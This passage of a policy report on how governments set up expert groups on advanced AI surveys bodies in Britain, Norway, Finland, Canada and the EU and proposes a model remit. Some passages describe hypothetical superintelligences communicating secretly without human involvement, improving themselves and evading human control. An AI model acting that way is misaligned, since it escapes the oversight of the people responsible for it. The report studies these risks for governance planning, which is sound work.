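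The same reorganisation moved the AI Security Institute from the technology department to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses the taskforce. This puts the people who know most about frontier models close to those planning how the government will use AI. The move could help the two groups learn from each other, but it could also draw the institute's researchers into urgent questions about public services.

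On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. The Prime Minister's Office says the committee will help the country benefit from AI while keeping the technology safe. Because its members are ministers, it can make departments act together, which neither the institute nor an outside group could do. Its purpose is broad enough to include advanced AI, and Burnham's warning about recursive self-improvement the same day suggests that he wants ministers to discuss it. They will still need somebody to work out what a much more capable system would mean for schools, taxes and defence. The institute has the technical knowledge for part of that work, but ministers would have to widen its remit or appoint other experts to do the rest.

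## What have other countries and international bodies set up?

Norway and Finland have each appointed an expert group that comes close to being a study group on advanced AI. Norway's group has until 1 March 2027 to advise on what AI means for national security. Finland's foreign minister asked a similar group for advice on foreign policy and security. In Canada, an advisory group on safe and secure AI serves the national AI safety institute. Several international panels assess where AI is heading. Any government can use their evidence, but the panels don't advise individual countries on their own laws, infrastructure or alliances.

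### What can a country gain without a leading AI company?

Most countries, including Norway, have no company that builds frontier models. Their governments usually can't examine a model before its release, and a developer in California loses little by ignoring them. In *Norge møter kunstig generell intelligens som passiv kunde*, an opinion piece for the Norwegian technology newspaper Digi, Seres (2026) complains that Norway is meeting AGI as a passive customer. It may still seem sensible for such countries to leave the study of advanced AI to the United States and Britain and buy the finished products.

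A government that only buys AI from abroad must still choose which public services may depend on it, how to keep them running if a supplier withdraws, and what to demand in the contract. Once a hospital has reorganised its work around one company's system, leaving becomes expensive. A study group could look at these choices before that happens.

A small country can also influence its neighbours. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digitalisation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The region's ministers have already adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty that addresses their countries' reliance on a few providers for critical services. A minister who chairs such meetings needs specific proposals, which a study group can supply.

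A country without a big AI industry has fewer commercial interests to protect at home, so its experts may find it easier to be blunt about company claims. But it has few specialists and little first-hand evidence about unreleased models, so its group would do better to take most of its evidence about capabilities from elsewhere and spend its time on what those capabilities mean for the country.

### Norway's project on AGI

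The Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) is a public body that advises parliament and the government. In May 2025 it began a project on what AGI could mean for Norway. The Board's *Scenarios for Artificial General Intelligence* gives the project's planned end date as October 2026, but another entry from the Board gives November 2025.

The Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) set out to find a working definition of AGI, describe the technical progress that could lead to it, and write scenarios for its role in Norwegian society. The scenarios could cover research, healthcare, public administration and national security. The Board planned to work with an expert group and hold workshops with citizens and interested organisations. Citizens can say which uses of AGI they would accept, and the US and British bodies have no comparable way of asking them.

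The planned outputs were a brief report on AGI, the workshops and the scenarios. It is unclear whether the Norwegian Board of Technology has published the brief report. While the project was running, the Board and Norway's national human rights institution, NIM, published a longer report, *Superintelligence, Power and Human Rights* (2025), the fourth of their yearly joint reports.

### Four futures for 2030

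Teknologirådet and NIM (2025) describe four scenarios that differ in who controls superintelligence. In all four, they assume that it arrives by 2030, after AI systems start to improve themselves, and that the United States and China are racing to develop it.

**Companies have control.** American and Chinese technology companies own the models, the data and the computers. Norway buys access, and the early results are impressive, with shorter waiting lists for healthcare and lower energy use in municipalities. But the systems run in foreign data centres, and when officials ask about a mistake, the company replies that it supplies the technology "as is". The Norwegian state has a duty to protect people's rights but can't inspect or change the system that makes decisions about them. The companies could change it but have no direct human rights obligations in Norway, so a patient's rights would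 depend largely on the terms of a contract.

**States have control.** Norway spends part of its oil fund, the state's huge investment fund, on a national AI company. It lets foreign developers use Norwegian data centres in exchange for advanced models and hardware. The resulting AI system improves welfare services and emergency planning, and the state remains legally responsible for the system's actions. But many people fear that the government also uses it for surveillance. A new supervisory authority and an ethics council struggle to overrule the system's recommendations. Rivalry between national superintelligences gives governments a reason to keep extending their emergency powers.

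In the **global control** scenario, US and Chinese intelligence agencies discover that their countries' superintelligences have been communicating without human involvement. Soon afterwards, the systems make identical scientific breakthroughs using secret data from both countries. Alarmed, the great powers agree to slow development, partly roll back the most advanced models and set up a World AI Control Panel. They also agree that no system may rewrite its own code or take control of military forces without human involvement. Norway appoints an AI ambassador, tries to mediate, and works with its neighbours on a "social democratic superintelligence" for the Nordic countries. Human rights are best protected in this scenario, though protection varies greatly between regions.

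**No one has control.** Developers release or leak powerful models, and thousands of groups, from universities to criminal networks, run their own superintelligent agents. One open system develops an antibiotic that saves millions of lives, but people also use it to make resistant bacteria. Norway still has laws on paper, but the authorities can't keep up. Rich people buy private protection, and everyone else is left without a state that can secure their rights.

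Teknologirådet and NIM conclude that human rights depend on someone legally accountable being in control, but they don't claim that any one model of control is right. They think relying on a commercial superintelligence for critical services would weaken democracy and national security, but that a state with its own superintelligence could become too powerful. They doubt that countries could regulate the technology alone, so they consider international cooperation increasingly important.

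### How useful are the scenarios?

The first scenario is probably the most useful to Norwegian ministers, because it starts from purchasing decisions that public bodies already make. The second is harder to believe, because Norway would have to go from having no frontier developer to owning one of the world's most advanced systems in about five years. It is still worth examining, because it shows that gaining independence from foreign companies would create a new problem at home.

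The OECD's scenarios for 2030 differ in how capable AI becomes. Those from Teknologirådet and NIM all assume an extreme level of capability and differ in who controls it. This is a good way to find out which rights are vulnerable, but it gives a finance minister little help in deciding how much to spend on preparing, because it includes no scenario in which progress slows and no estimate of how likely each scenario is. Dependence on foreign suppliers could be a serious problem even if AI never became superintelligent. A fuller study would therefore vary both who controls AI and how capable it is.

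Teknologirådet and NIM present the doubts about superintelligence fairly. They include Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread slowly, and warn that both companies seeking money and critics seeking attention benefit from hype. But they get some technical details wrong. They write that xAI's planned Grok 5 model would have about six million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, when Elon Musk had said six trillion. They also write that AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would surpass people at most kinds of task by 2047, but the survey asked about every task. Neither mistake affects their main interest, the analysis of human rights. A report on when and how AGI might arrive would need closer technical review.

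The Board and NIM also chose the report's subject themselves, without a request from the government. Their conclusions are too general for a ministry to carry out directly. For example, the Board and NIM say that openness and effective enforcement matter, but not which Norwegian law to change or which services to keep free of foreign AI.

### Norway's expert group on AI and security

On 13 November 2026 the Norwegian government appointed an expert group on AI. The digitalisation ministry's announcement, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026), describes it as a fast-working group on what AI means for the country's fundamental security interests. The group has eight members and will deliver its recommendations by 1 March 2027, according to *Norway Weighs AI Threats* (Teige, 2026).

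Its chair is Olav Lysne, a professor at Oslo Metropolitan University and director of the research centre SimulaMet. Jørgenrud (2026) reports in *Lysne får hasteoppdrag om KI-trusler* that Lysne has previously led government committees on digital vulnerability and national control of infrastructure. He should therefore know how to get facts from ministries and write recommendations they can use.

The group's subject, AI and national security, is broad enough to include advanced AI, but members could also fill a report with fake videos, phishing and today's cyberattacks. Jørgenrud (2026) writes in *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen* that the government is taking the most extreme scenarios seriously, from biological weapons to technology that gets completely out of control. This suggests that the group will give future systems some attention, although members could discuss both dangers using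 only current models.

The government plans to present a new national AI strategy and revise its national security strategy in the first half of 2027, and it has already decided that the group's recommendations will inform both. This does not oblige the government to reply to the group, but the experts have a good chance of being heard because officials will be drafting both documents when the report arrives.

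The disadvantage is that the members have only about fifteen weeks from their first meeting, including Christmas. They can review existing evidence, interview officials and compare the options, but they can hardly carry out new tests or build a forecasting model, so they will have to rely on others for evidence about what the next generation of AI could do. A short deadline suits a first report, particularly if the government intends to return to the subject later.

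Norway's AI rules also have to be compatible with the EU's. Jørgenrud asked the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, whether Norway could adopt rules that go further than the EU's AI Act. That depends on Norway's agreements with the EU as well as on the dangers of AI, so an international panel is unlikely to answer the question.

Of the national bodies described so far, Lysne's group probably comes closest to an expert study group on advanced AI. It is temporary, led by an academic, and meant to advise the government rather than run a programme. The main doubt is how much of its report will concern systems that don't exist yet.

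### Finland's working group

Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, announced a comparable group in September 2026. It brings together Finnish and international experts to analyse what AI means for the country's foreign policy and security, according to a news item on the Russian technology site iXBT (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Финляндия создаёт экспертную группу по ИИ-безопасности*). Its recommendations were due by the end of November.

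Valtonen said AI's effects on the economy and everyday work had received more attention than its effects on the balance of power between states. The group's subjects include dependence on foreign technology, exposure to security threats, and whether Europe can make its own decisions about technology. These are good subjects for a foreign ministry and would still matter if AI progressed slowly.

Including foreign experts makes sense when a country has few specialists of its own. It may make secret information harder to share, but most of the Finnish group's subjects require little of it. The ministry also set up a secretariat, and the Pentagon's committee would have benefited from having one. Finland's group, like Norway's, appears to cover AI's effects on security in general, not only those of advanced AI.

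### Canada's advisory group and the campaign for a wider response

Canada has one of the world's most experienced groups of AI researchers but no company that rivals the leading American developers. Its federal government founded an AI safety institute, which now has a Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group. Such a group can help an institute choose its research, as the expert board of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce was meant to do, but this is a different task from investigating how the whole country should prepare.

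The campaign group AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada) wants the government to do much more. Its October 2025 white paper, *Preparing for the AI Crisis* (Tessari L'Allié, 2025), counts the safety institute and its advisory group among the most forward-looking steps Canada had taken, but concludes that the government had not yet responded to AGI. The 2024 budget committed 2.4 billion dollars to AI, mostly for computing power and adoption. Only about 0.1 billion (4 per cent) was for displaced workers and the safety institute.

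That conclusion is slightly too harsh. The Privy Council Office had already helped to run its AI security exercise that spring, and Canada had helped fund the UK AI Security Institute's alignment research. Funding another country's programme is reasonable for a government that can't match that programme's technical staff. But an exercise and a research grant don't provide Canadian ministers with guidance on tax revenue or unemployment insurance.

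AIGS Canada takes AI companies' short timelines seriously. Its chart puts AGI at 2027 and superintelligence at 2029, both with question marks. AIGS Canada warned in the white paper that governments might have less than 18 months to put global solutions in place, which would give them until about April 2027. It expects several crises to overlap, including major accidents, conflict between states, mass unemployment and public unrest.

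The white paper's proposals for the government fall into seven areas:

- hiring experts, and setting up task forces and committees to study the issues
- hosting international talks on AGI and proposing treaties
- strengthening cyberdefences and preparing for wider access to biological and chemical weapons
- securing computing power within Canada and banning unacceptable AI capabilities
- preparing the tax system for lower income from employment
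- funding research on when AGI might arrive and how to make it safe
- consulting the public.

A study group would be a small part of this programme, and Tessari L'Allié doesn't specify its members, deadline or powers. The list would still be a good starting point for a Canadian study group's remit. For instance, the item on taxes could lead the group to ask how the federal government would pay for assistance if income tax revenue fell quickly while unemployment rose.

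The most distinctive proposal is for Canada to lead the search for a global agreement. Tessari L'Allié argues that no country can protect its citizens from AGI alone, so "every responsible path forward" requires a deal between states. Canada could be a neutral broker because it has respected researchers, a good reputation abroad and little chance of building AGI first. On this view, Canada's lack of a leading AI company is an advantage, because other countries would be less likely to suspect it of writing rules to protect its own developers.

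The United States and China may not want a deal, whoever proposes it. Tessari L'Allié argues that both risk losing control of any AGI they build and would face millions of unemployed workers, so a crisis could make them more willing to cooperate. That is plausible, but the white paper also warns that waiting for the crisis could leave too little time to respond. China might also doubt that a close US ally is neutral. A study group could test the idea at little expense by asking which terms both countries might accept and how anyone would verify them.

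### Institutes and commissions elsewhere

Several other countries have set up standing institutes. Japan and Singapore established AI safety institutes in 2024, and South Korea opened one that November. In January 2025 France announced its own institute, INESIA, which connects existing public bodies instead of creating a new one. In February 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions, began to represent China in similar discussions. These organisations test systems, do research or work on standards, and their staff could support a national study group.

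They can also bring together experts from other countries. The World Economic Forum's *Network of Global Future Councils* lists Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's institute, as Bengio's co-chair on its AGI council. A small state can evidently influence this field without building a frontier model. In 2025 Singapore hosted a conference where researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, agreed on priorities for AI safety research.

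France and Germany have also had temporary commissions on AI in general, rather than on advanced AI specifically. France's AI Commission, which the government set up in 2023, made 25 recommendations in March 2024, mainly on investment, skills, research and access to data. The German parliament's commission had 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts, and ran from 2018 to 2020, finishing two years before the release of ChatGPT. The German format could be useful for a study group on advanced AI, because members of parliament who have spent two years discussing a subject with experts may be better prepared to legislate on it than those who only receive a report.

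### Can an international panel replace a national group?

International panels already study advanced AI, so a government could decide that it doesn't need its own experts. The table compares four of these panels.

| Panel | Members | Remit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated mostly by governments | Evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to manage them | Second full report, February 2026 |
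| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity | AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, except in military uses | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
| AGI panel of the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly | AI researchers and specialists in policy | What the General Assembly should do about AGI | Report with proposals for the UN, May 2025 |
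| Scientific panel under the EU AI Act | Up to 60 independent experts | Advice on enforcing the EU's rules for general-purpose models | Advice and alerts to the EU's AI Office |

The International AI Safety Report is the most useful of the four as evidence. It assesses research on capabilities and risks in far more detail than eight people could manage in fifteen weeks. Governments with very different interests can also cite the same findings, which makes it easier to start a negotiation. Norway had no nominee on the first edition's advisory panel, but Norwegian experts can use the report as freely as anyone else.

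The UN panel has wider political legitimacy because it was created by the General Assembly, to which all member states belong. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers opportunities as well as risks, according to its full title. One of its main findings is that AI's performance is improving faster than people's ability to measure or steer it, according to Knudsen (2026), in *FN-rapport*. This is a good reason for a government to prepare, but it doesn't show what to prepare first. Military uses are also excluded, although they make up much of what Norway's and Finland's groups need to study.

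The former presidents' panel is the only one of the four with a remit specifically for AGI. Its members proposed a special session of the General Assembly, a global observatory to watch for progress towards AGI, a certification scheme for safe systems, a UN convention, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency. The Council consists of former presidents of the General Assembly, so it cannot make the current assembly act on these recommendations.

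The EU panel is the least like a study group but has the most direct connection to law. If its experts suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal alert, and the European Commission can then investigate. Member states can also ask the experts for help with enforcement. But the panel exists to support one law, so it isn't responsible for advising a country on defence, taxes or what to do if a foreign supplier cuts off access.

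Countries can share evidence about AI, but each needs advice suited to its own circumstances. Suppose an international panel found that a new model could reliably break into the control systems of power stations. The finding would be valid in every country. A Norwegian group would still have to find out which hydropower plants, the source of most of Norway's electricity, use the vulnerable software. It would also need to know whether anyone can legally order the owners to disconnect it, and whether a NATO ally would help repair it before an attack.

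A Norwegian group could study a more unusual question that no international panel has much reason to take up. Norway's oil fund already owns shares in Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. If AI made these companies much richer while reducing employment in Norway, the fund could gain as income tax revenue fell. AIGS Canada lists buying stakes in foreign AI developers, with seats on their boards, as one way for a country to influence them. The Norwegian group could ask whether the fund should use its existing shares for that purpose, or whether doing so would damage its reputation as a purely financial investor.

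International reports also go out of date. The second International AI Safety Report was ten months old by December 2026, and companies had since released several generations of models. A national group can update the most important findings when it starts work if it has someone who can judge the new evidence. Otherwise, it might repeat the old conclusions or trust the latest company announcement too much.

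International panels can replace much of a national group's research on the technology, but not its advice. This makes a small group more practical, since a country doesn't need a hundred specialists to advise its government on how to use the panels' findings. Neighbouring countries could share more of the work. The Nordic and Baltic states depend on many of the same technology suppliers and undersea cables, and Norway's year as chair would be a good time to propose a joint study of the weaknesses this creates. Some of the legal advice would still have to be separate, because Norway and Iceland are outside the EU and the other six are in it.

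## How would a government form such a group?

Forming an expert group takes nine decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones. For example, if a ministry creates the group by letter, the group won't have the power to demand documents from a company. Choosing members is the hardest decision, because the people who know frontier AI best often work for the companies that build it or own shares in them.

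### Who appoints the group?

A prime minister can make every ministry cooperate, which is useful because AI affects defence, taxes and hospitals. When Andy Burnham launched his AI Taskforce, the Cabinet Office promised to put AI "at the very centre of government". But a group set up by a prime minister depends on that politician's interest and may not outlast their time in office.

A single ministry can act quickly and lend its own staff, but it has less influence over the rest of government. Norway's digitalisation ministry (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet) appointed Olav Lysne's group on AI and national security. The ministry knows the technology, but the defence and justice ministries will probably have to carry out much of the group's advice.

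A parliament can give a group more independence from ministers by setting it up in law. This is the usual route in the United States, where statutes required 58 per cent of the 1,021 federal advisory committees in the 2023 financial year and presidents only 3 per cent, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide for Congress (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024). But legislation takes time, and ministers may ignore a group they did not want.

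For advanced AI, the best compromise is probably for the prime minister to appoint the group and for the group to report to parliament and the government on the same day. Ministers then can't hold back an unwelcome report while they decide what to say about it.

### What legal form should it take?

A group created by executive decision is quick to set up and easy to abolish. In 2019 President Trump ordered US agencies to end at least a third of the advisory committees they had set up at their own discretion, though the order could not end committees that Congress had created. The Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority according to Stan, could be abolished just as quickly. A statute protects a group from this and can give it legal powers, but it also fixes the wording of the remit, which is a disadvantage when the subject changes every few months.

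Many governments also have general rules for expert groups. The American rules mostly cover how a group conducts its work, while the Nordic rules deal more with what happens to its report.

### The US Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, after finding that advisory committees had multiplied and that many worked out of public view. The Act covers most committees that the President or an agency sets up or controls, if at least one member is not a federal employee. Before its first meeting, a committee must file a charter stating its mission and duties. The charter lapses after two years unless the agency renews it or a statute provides otherwise.

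The Act has three main requirements:

- **Balanced membership.** Members must be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and in the work the committee has to do. An agency that sets up a committee at its own discretion must explain in a written plan how it will find candidates and which views it wants. On advanced AI, a balanced committee would need people who expect AGI soon and people who doubt it.
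- **Open meetings.** The agency must announce each meeting at least 15 days ahead, and anyone can submit a written statement. A committee can close a meeting for specific reasons, such as protecting trade secrets.
- **Public records.** The committee must keep detailed minutes, which the chair certifies, and any report goes to the Library of Congress for public inspection.

The Act still lets members meet in private to do research or draft papers, and it exempts subcommittees that report only to their parent committee. Some privacy is useful, because experts find it easier to change their minds without an audience. In 2020 Congress's auditors also found that some committees had broken the rules on minutes.

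The government also keeps considerable control. A federal official must approve every agenda and attend every meeting. This prevents committees from straying beyond their remit, but an official who dislikes a subject could keep it off the agenda.

### The Nordic commission of inquiry

In the Nordic countries, governments often appoint a temporary commission of inquiry before they change an important law. In Norway, the government appoints a chair and members, often academics, officials and people from interest groups, and gives them a written mandate. The commission investigates with the help of a secretariat and publishes a report, which can include dissents from its members. The ministry sends the report to affected organisations and the public for comment, normally for three months. The government then decides whether to propose a law or a policy to parliament.

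Sweden sometimes appoints members of parliament from several parties to a commission. This can help a proposal survive a change of government, because the opposition helped write it. That is especially useful for advanced AI, since the preparations may take longer than one parliamentary term.

The main problem is speed. Norway appointed a commission on AI in universities on 21 March 2025, and its report, Kunnskapsdepartementet's *Kunstig intelligens i høyere utdanning* (2026), came out nineteen and a half months later, on 6 November 2026. If the length of cyber tasks AI can reliably complete kept doubling every five months, the rate the UK AI Security Institute found, it would grow about fifteenfold in that time.

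Norway also uses a shorter form, the fast-working expert group. In 2024 it appointed eight people to learn from that year's elections abroad and recommend protections against AI before its own election in 2025. The Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development's *Expert group* sets a deadline of 31 December 2024. Lysne's group follows the same pattern. A fast-working group still has outside experts and a deadline, but it has little time to hear from anyone else.

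### How should the remit define advanced AI?

The group's remit can define advanced AI by comparison with people, by the computing power used in training, or by what the systems can do. A list of capabilities avoids both arguments about AGI and computing thresholds that go out of date, but it may leave out an ability that nobody foresaw.

The best wording probably combines a list of the abilities that matter most to the country with a baseline that moves forward with each report. Members could add to the list.

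The remit also has to specify which kinds of harm the group should consider. In November 2023 the Norwegian think tank Senter for langsiktig politikk, in its *Innspill til ny nasjonal digitaliseringsstrategi* (2023), asked the government for a commission of inquiry into AI and security. It wanted the commission to cover accidents, in which AI behaves in ways nobody intended, and effects on society as a whole, as well as hostile states and criminals. It also asked for scenarios of future AI. This is a good basis for a remit because a security agency, left to itself, will naturally look for enemies. A broad remit takes longer to fulfil, however, and the Norwegian elections group could finish quickly partly because it had one event to prepare for.

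### How should it choose members?

Ministers can pick members themselves or invite applications. Direct appointment is faster, but a minister may choose people who already agree with the government. The European Commission's *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) normally require a public call that stays open for at least four weeks, except in urgent cases. The delay is worthwhile because a public call can find experts whom no official has met.

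Expert groups vary widely in size. The EU's scientific panel on AI has 60 members, and the median US advisory committee had 16 in 2020, according to Stuessy and Marchsteiner. A larger group covers more subjects but has more trouble discussing a draft.

The government must also decide in what capacity each member sits. US law distinguishes experts who give their own best judgement from representatives who speak for an industry, a union or another interest. Independent experts have to disclose their finances and resolve conflicts of interest, while representatives don't because they are expected to be partial. The EU's rules make a similar distinction. A company employee can legitimately sit as a representative, but there is a risk if the government presents that person as an independent expert.

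### Industry influence on the EU's High-Level Expert Group

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018 to write ethics guidelines and advise on policy and investment. When the guidelines came out in April 2019, the group had 52 members. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* counted 23 from companies, including Google, IBM and Airbus, and three from business associations. Only four were experts in ethics. The Commission had planned for fewer business members and more from civil society, according to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022).

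Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was a member. The group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to propose "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring and automatic face recognition. According to Metzinger, industry representatives threatened to leave if the word "non-negotiable" stayed in the document. The chair, a former Nokia executive, told him to remove it. The published guidelines describe "critical concerns" instead.

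In slides for a European Parliament event that March, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". He later accused companies of "ethics washing", by which he meant prolonging ethical debate to delay or prevent binding laws. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, had helped Metzinger draft passages that the group did not use. Yet Metzinger also thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject, according to extracts from his article in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

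Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who represented the trade association DigitalEurope on the group, replied that its work was balanced and did not favour industry. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI* quotes her as saying that Europe needed to avoid both misuse of AI and harm to innovation. The Commission pointed to the members' broad expertise and diverse views, and said there were few ethicists because the group also worked on other subjects.

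These replies defend the group's composition but don't address the claim about the threat to leave. Like Metzinger, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC said that industry had got the red lines removed. She named Bonefeld-Dahl, who declined to comment. But Bergmann, who worked for a company, helped to write the red lines. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues reserve the term "regulatory capture" for industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest. By that standard, giving a company a seat isn't capture in itself, but removing a proposed ban because companies threatened to walk out could be.

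Another deletion matters more for a study group on advanced AI. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including AI so intelligent that it might become independent of people. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed in. The group reduced it to a footnote, which lists superintelligence among risks that "many others consider" unrealistic. Floridi's laboratory at Oxford received money from Google and Microsoft, but he said funders had no influence on his advice, and there is no evidence that they caused the objection. Because both objectors were academics, a ban on company members would not have saved the section, but a remit that required the group to consider future systems might have.

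The European Commission says its scientific panel of experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement on 9 October 2026.

### Which remedies for conflicts of interest work?

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, though it only helps readers judge a report and doesn't change who wrote it. The 2016 rules already required independent members to declare their interests, but the Commission refused a request to see the High-Level Expert Group's declarations, saying they contained personal data. The scientific panel's declarations, by contrast, are public. Members should also have to declare who funds their employers, because EUobserver found at least nine academics and civil society members whose institutions had financial ties to big technology companies.

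Recusal means members step aside when their own interests come up. The European Commission can exclude an expert from particular meetings, from drafting or from a vote. Recusal works well when the question is whether one company's model is safe, but badly when it is how soon AI will transform the economy. The answer to that question affects every AI company's value, so a member with a conflict of interest would have to sit out most of the meetings.

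Divestment, or selling the shares, removes the financial interest directly. Total divestment is unrealistic, since ordinary pension funds hold shares in Microsoft and Alphabet. Requiring members to sell shares they hold directly is more realistic, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and a strict rule would exclude some former employees with valuable knowledge. The EU's draft rules for its scientific panel required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, but the final version only requires independence from AI providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). Members can't work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare other interests, which would presumably include shares.

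A government could also give company experts seats without a vote. The US commission on childhood vaccines has nine voting members, who are health professionals, lawyers and members of the public, while the heads of the main health agencies sit without a vote. Company engineers in such seats could correct technical errors as they came up. But members without a vote can still threaten to leave, and the red lines disappeared after such a threat.

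Finally, companies can give evidence without being members. The scientific panel can hold hearings, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires it to publish who took part and what they concluded. Governments can also find people outside the companies who understand frontier AI. The panel's 60 members include former OpenAI staff and researchers who test models for independent organisations.

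Companies can still influence a group they don't sit on. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and more than 1,000 people took part. But two campaign groups claimed that Google, OpenAI and other large companies had privileged access, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. A study group could reduce this problem by publishing a list of its meetings with companies and giving critics the same opportunity to comment on drafts.

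The most sensible approach is for the government to take evidence from companies but give them no seats, bar members from working for AI developers or holding their shares directly, and publish all members' declarations of interests. Members can recuse themselves where other conflicts remain, such as on matters involving a former employer. Under these rules, the group will sometimes learn about a new technique later than a company engineer would. It can fix that by asking the engineer, which is easier than fixing distrust of its report.

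### Secretariat and budget

Part-time members rarely write a long report themselves, so the staff have a lot of influence over it. Officials on loan know how government works and cost little extra, but their careers depend on the ministries the group may criticise. Staff the chair hires are more independent but take longer to recruit. Two parts of the European Commission provide the scientific panel's secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure.

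How the government pays members also affects what they work on. The EU pays panel members to work on tasks that its AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no fee for work they start themselves, such as warning the office about a dangerous model. A daily rate for all agreed work would avoid this. Unpaid membership is cheaper, but it favours people whose employers will give them the time, and those employers may be AI companies.

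### Access to company and secret information

A group can ask companies for information, get it through a public body that already has access, or obtain its own legal powers to demand it. Asking is quick, but companies can refuse. Legal powers may lead to court cases that outlast the group.

The EU's scientific panel can ask the AI Office to obtain information about a general-purpose model if a member leading a task needs it and at least a third of the panel agrees. The panel has 60 members, so a request needs the support of at least 20, which may be hard to get quickly. The office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it approves, the Commission sends a formal request to the company, and only the members working on that task see the answer.

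A national study group in a country without frontier developers could publish the names of companies that refuse to answer its questions, which would embarrass those that have promised openness. The country's own standing institute or security services may also know more than they can publish.

To let the group use classified material, the government can give security clearances to every member or only a few. Clearing everyone lets the whole group discuss the same evidence, but it delays the start and may rule out foreign experts. Clearing a few is faster, but the others have to trust conclusions they can't check. A small country will usually do better to clear a few, provided those members tell the rest how much the classified evidence changed their views.

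### Timetable and updates

A short deadline gets advice to ministers while they can still use it. The elections group had to finish well before the 2025 vote, and Stan reports a 120-day deadline for the Super Intelligence Force. A longer deadline leaves time to commission tests and hear from people who disagree, but some of the evidence will be out of date by publication.

An interim report followed by a full one gets some of the benefits of both. Regular updates matter more for advanced AI than for most subjects, but they are what governments are most likely to forget to fund. The time allowed for the first report should be counted from when the staff are in place, because recruitment could otherwise use up much of it.

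### What should the group publish?

The simplest rule is for the group to publish its own report and put secrets in a separate annex. Ministers will want to check the report for security problems first, which is reasonable if they have a deadline and can't alter the conclusions. The EU's scientific panel must publish its opinions and recommendations except where they would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is too vague for a national study group, since an official could apply it to almost any finding about competition with China.

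Members who disagree should be able to publish their objections. The Commission's 2016 rules allow this when an expert group votes, according to EUbusiness. If the High-Level Expert Group had published Metzinger's red lines as a minority opinion, readers would have seen what the majority rejected.

### Must the government reply?

No government will promise in advance to follow a study group's advice, but it can promise to reply. US law generally requires a reply only to presidential advisory committees. When one of these committees publishes a report, the President must tell Congress within a year what the government will do about the recommendations, or why it will do nothing. The President's science advisers are such a committee, so this duty would probably apply to their report on AI risk if they publish it.

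A deadline for the government to respond to the group's report has to balance speed against substance. If it is too short, ministers will say that they are considering the matter, but after a year the evidence will have changed. British departments normally have two months to answer a report from a parliamentary select committee, while committees of Canada's House of Commons can ask for a response within 120 days.

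### A model remit

The following remit is an illustration for a mid-sized country with no frontier AI company. No government has adopted it.

> **Expert Group on Advanced AI: terms of reference**
>
> 1. The prime minister appoints the group after a public call for applications. It reports to the prime minister and parliament at the same time.
> 2. "Advanced AI" means AI systems more capable and more general than those in wide use on the date of each report, including systems that nobody has built yet.
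> 3. The group will examine AI that could automate AI research, carry out cyberattacks on its own, help people make biological weapons, evade human control, or replace a large share of paid work. It may add other capabilities.
> 4. For each capability, the group will say what could happen and by when, how confident members are, which indicators to watch, and what the government should do now or later.
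> 5. The group has twelve members, who serve in a personal capacity and are paid for about three days a month.
> 6. Members may not work for an AI developer, have a contract with one or hold its shares directly. The group publishes their declarations of interest.
> 7. The chair appoints four full-time staff and controls the budget.
> 8. Companies may give evidence but have no seats. The group publishes a list of its meetings with them and names any company that refuses a request for information.
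> 9. Members with security clearance may see secret material and will put it in a separate annex.
> 10. The group delivers an interim report three months after the staff start work and a final report after nine months. It then publishes an update every six months.
> 11. The group decides the text of its reports. Any member may add a dissent.
> 12. The government replies to each recommendation in writing within 90 days, giving either an action and a date or a reason for refusing.
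> 13. The group's remit ends after two years unless parliament renews it.

**Twelve members** are enough to cover the subject: a chair, three AI researchers, two forecasters, two specialists in cyber and biological security, an economist, a lawyer, a defence expert and someone who has run public services. In a two-hour meeting, each could speak for ten minutes. A group of eight, like Norway's, would leave gaps in such a broad remit. A small country would find it harder to fill 16 seats, the American median, with people who have no ties to AI companies.

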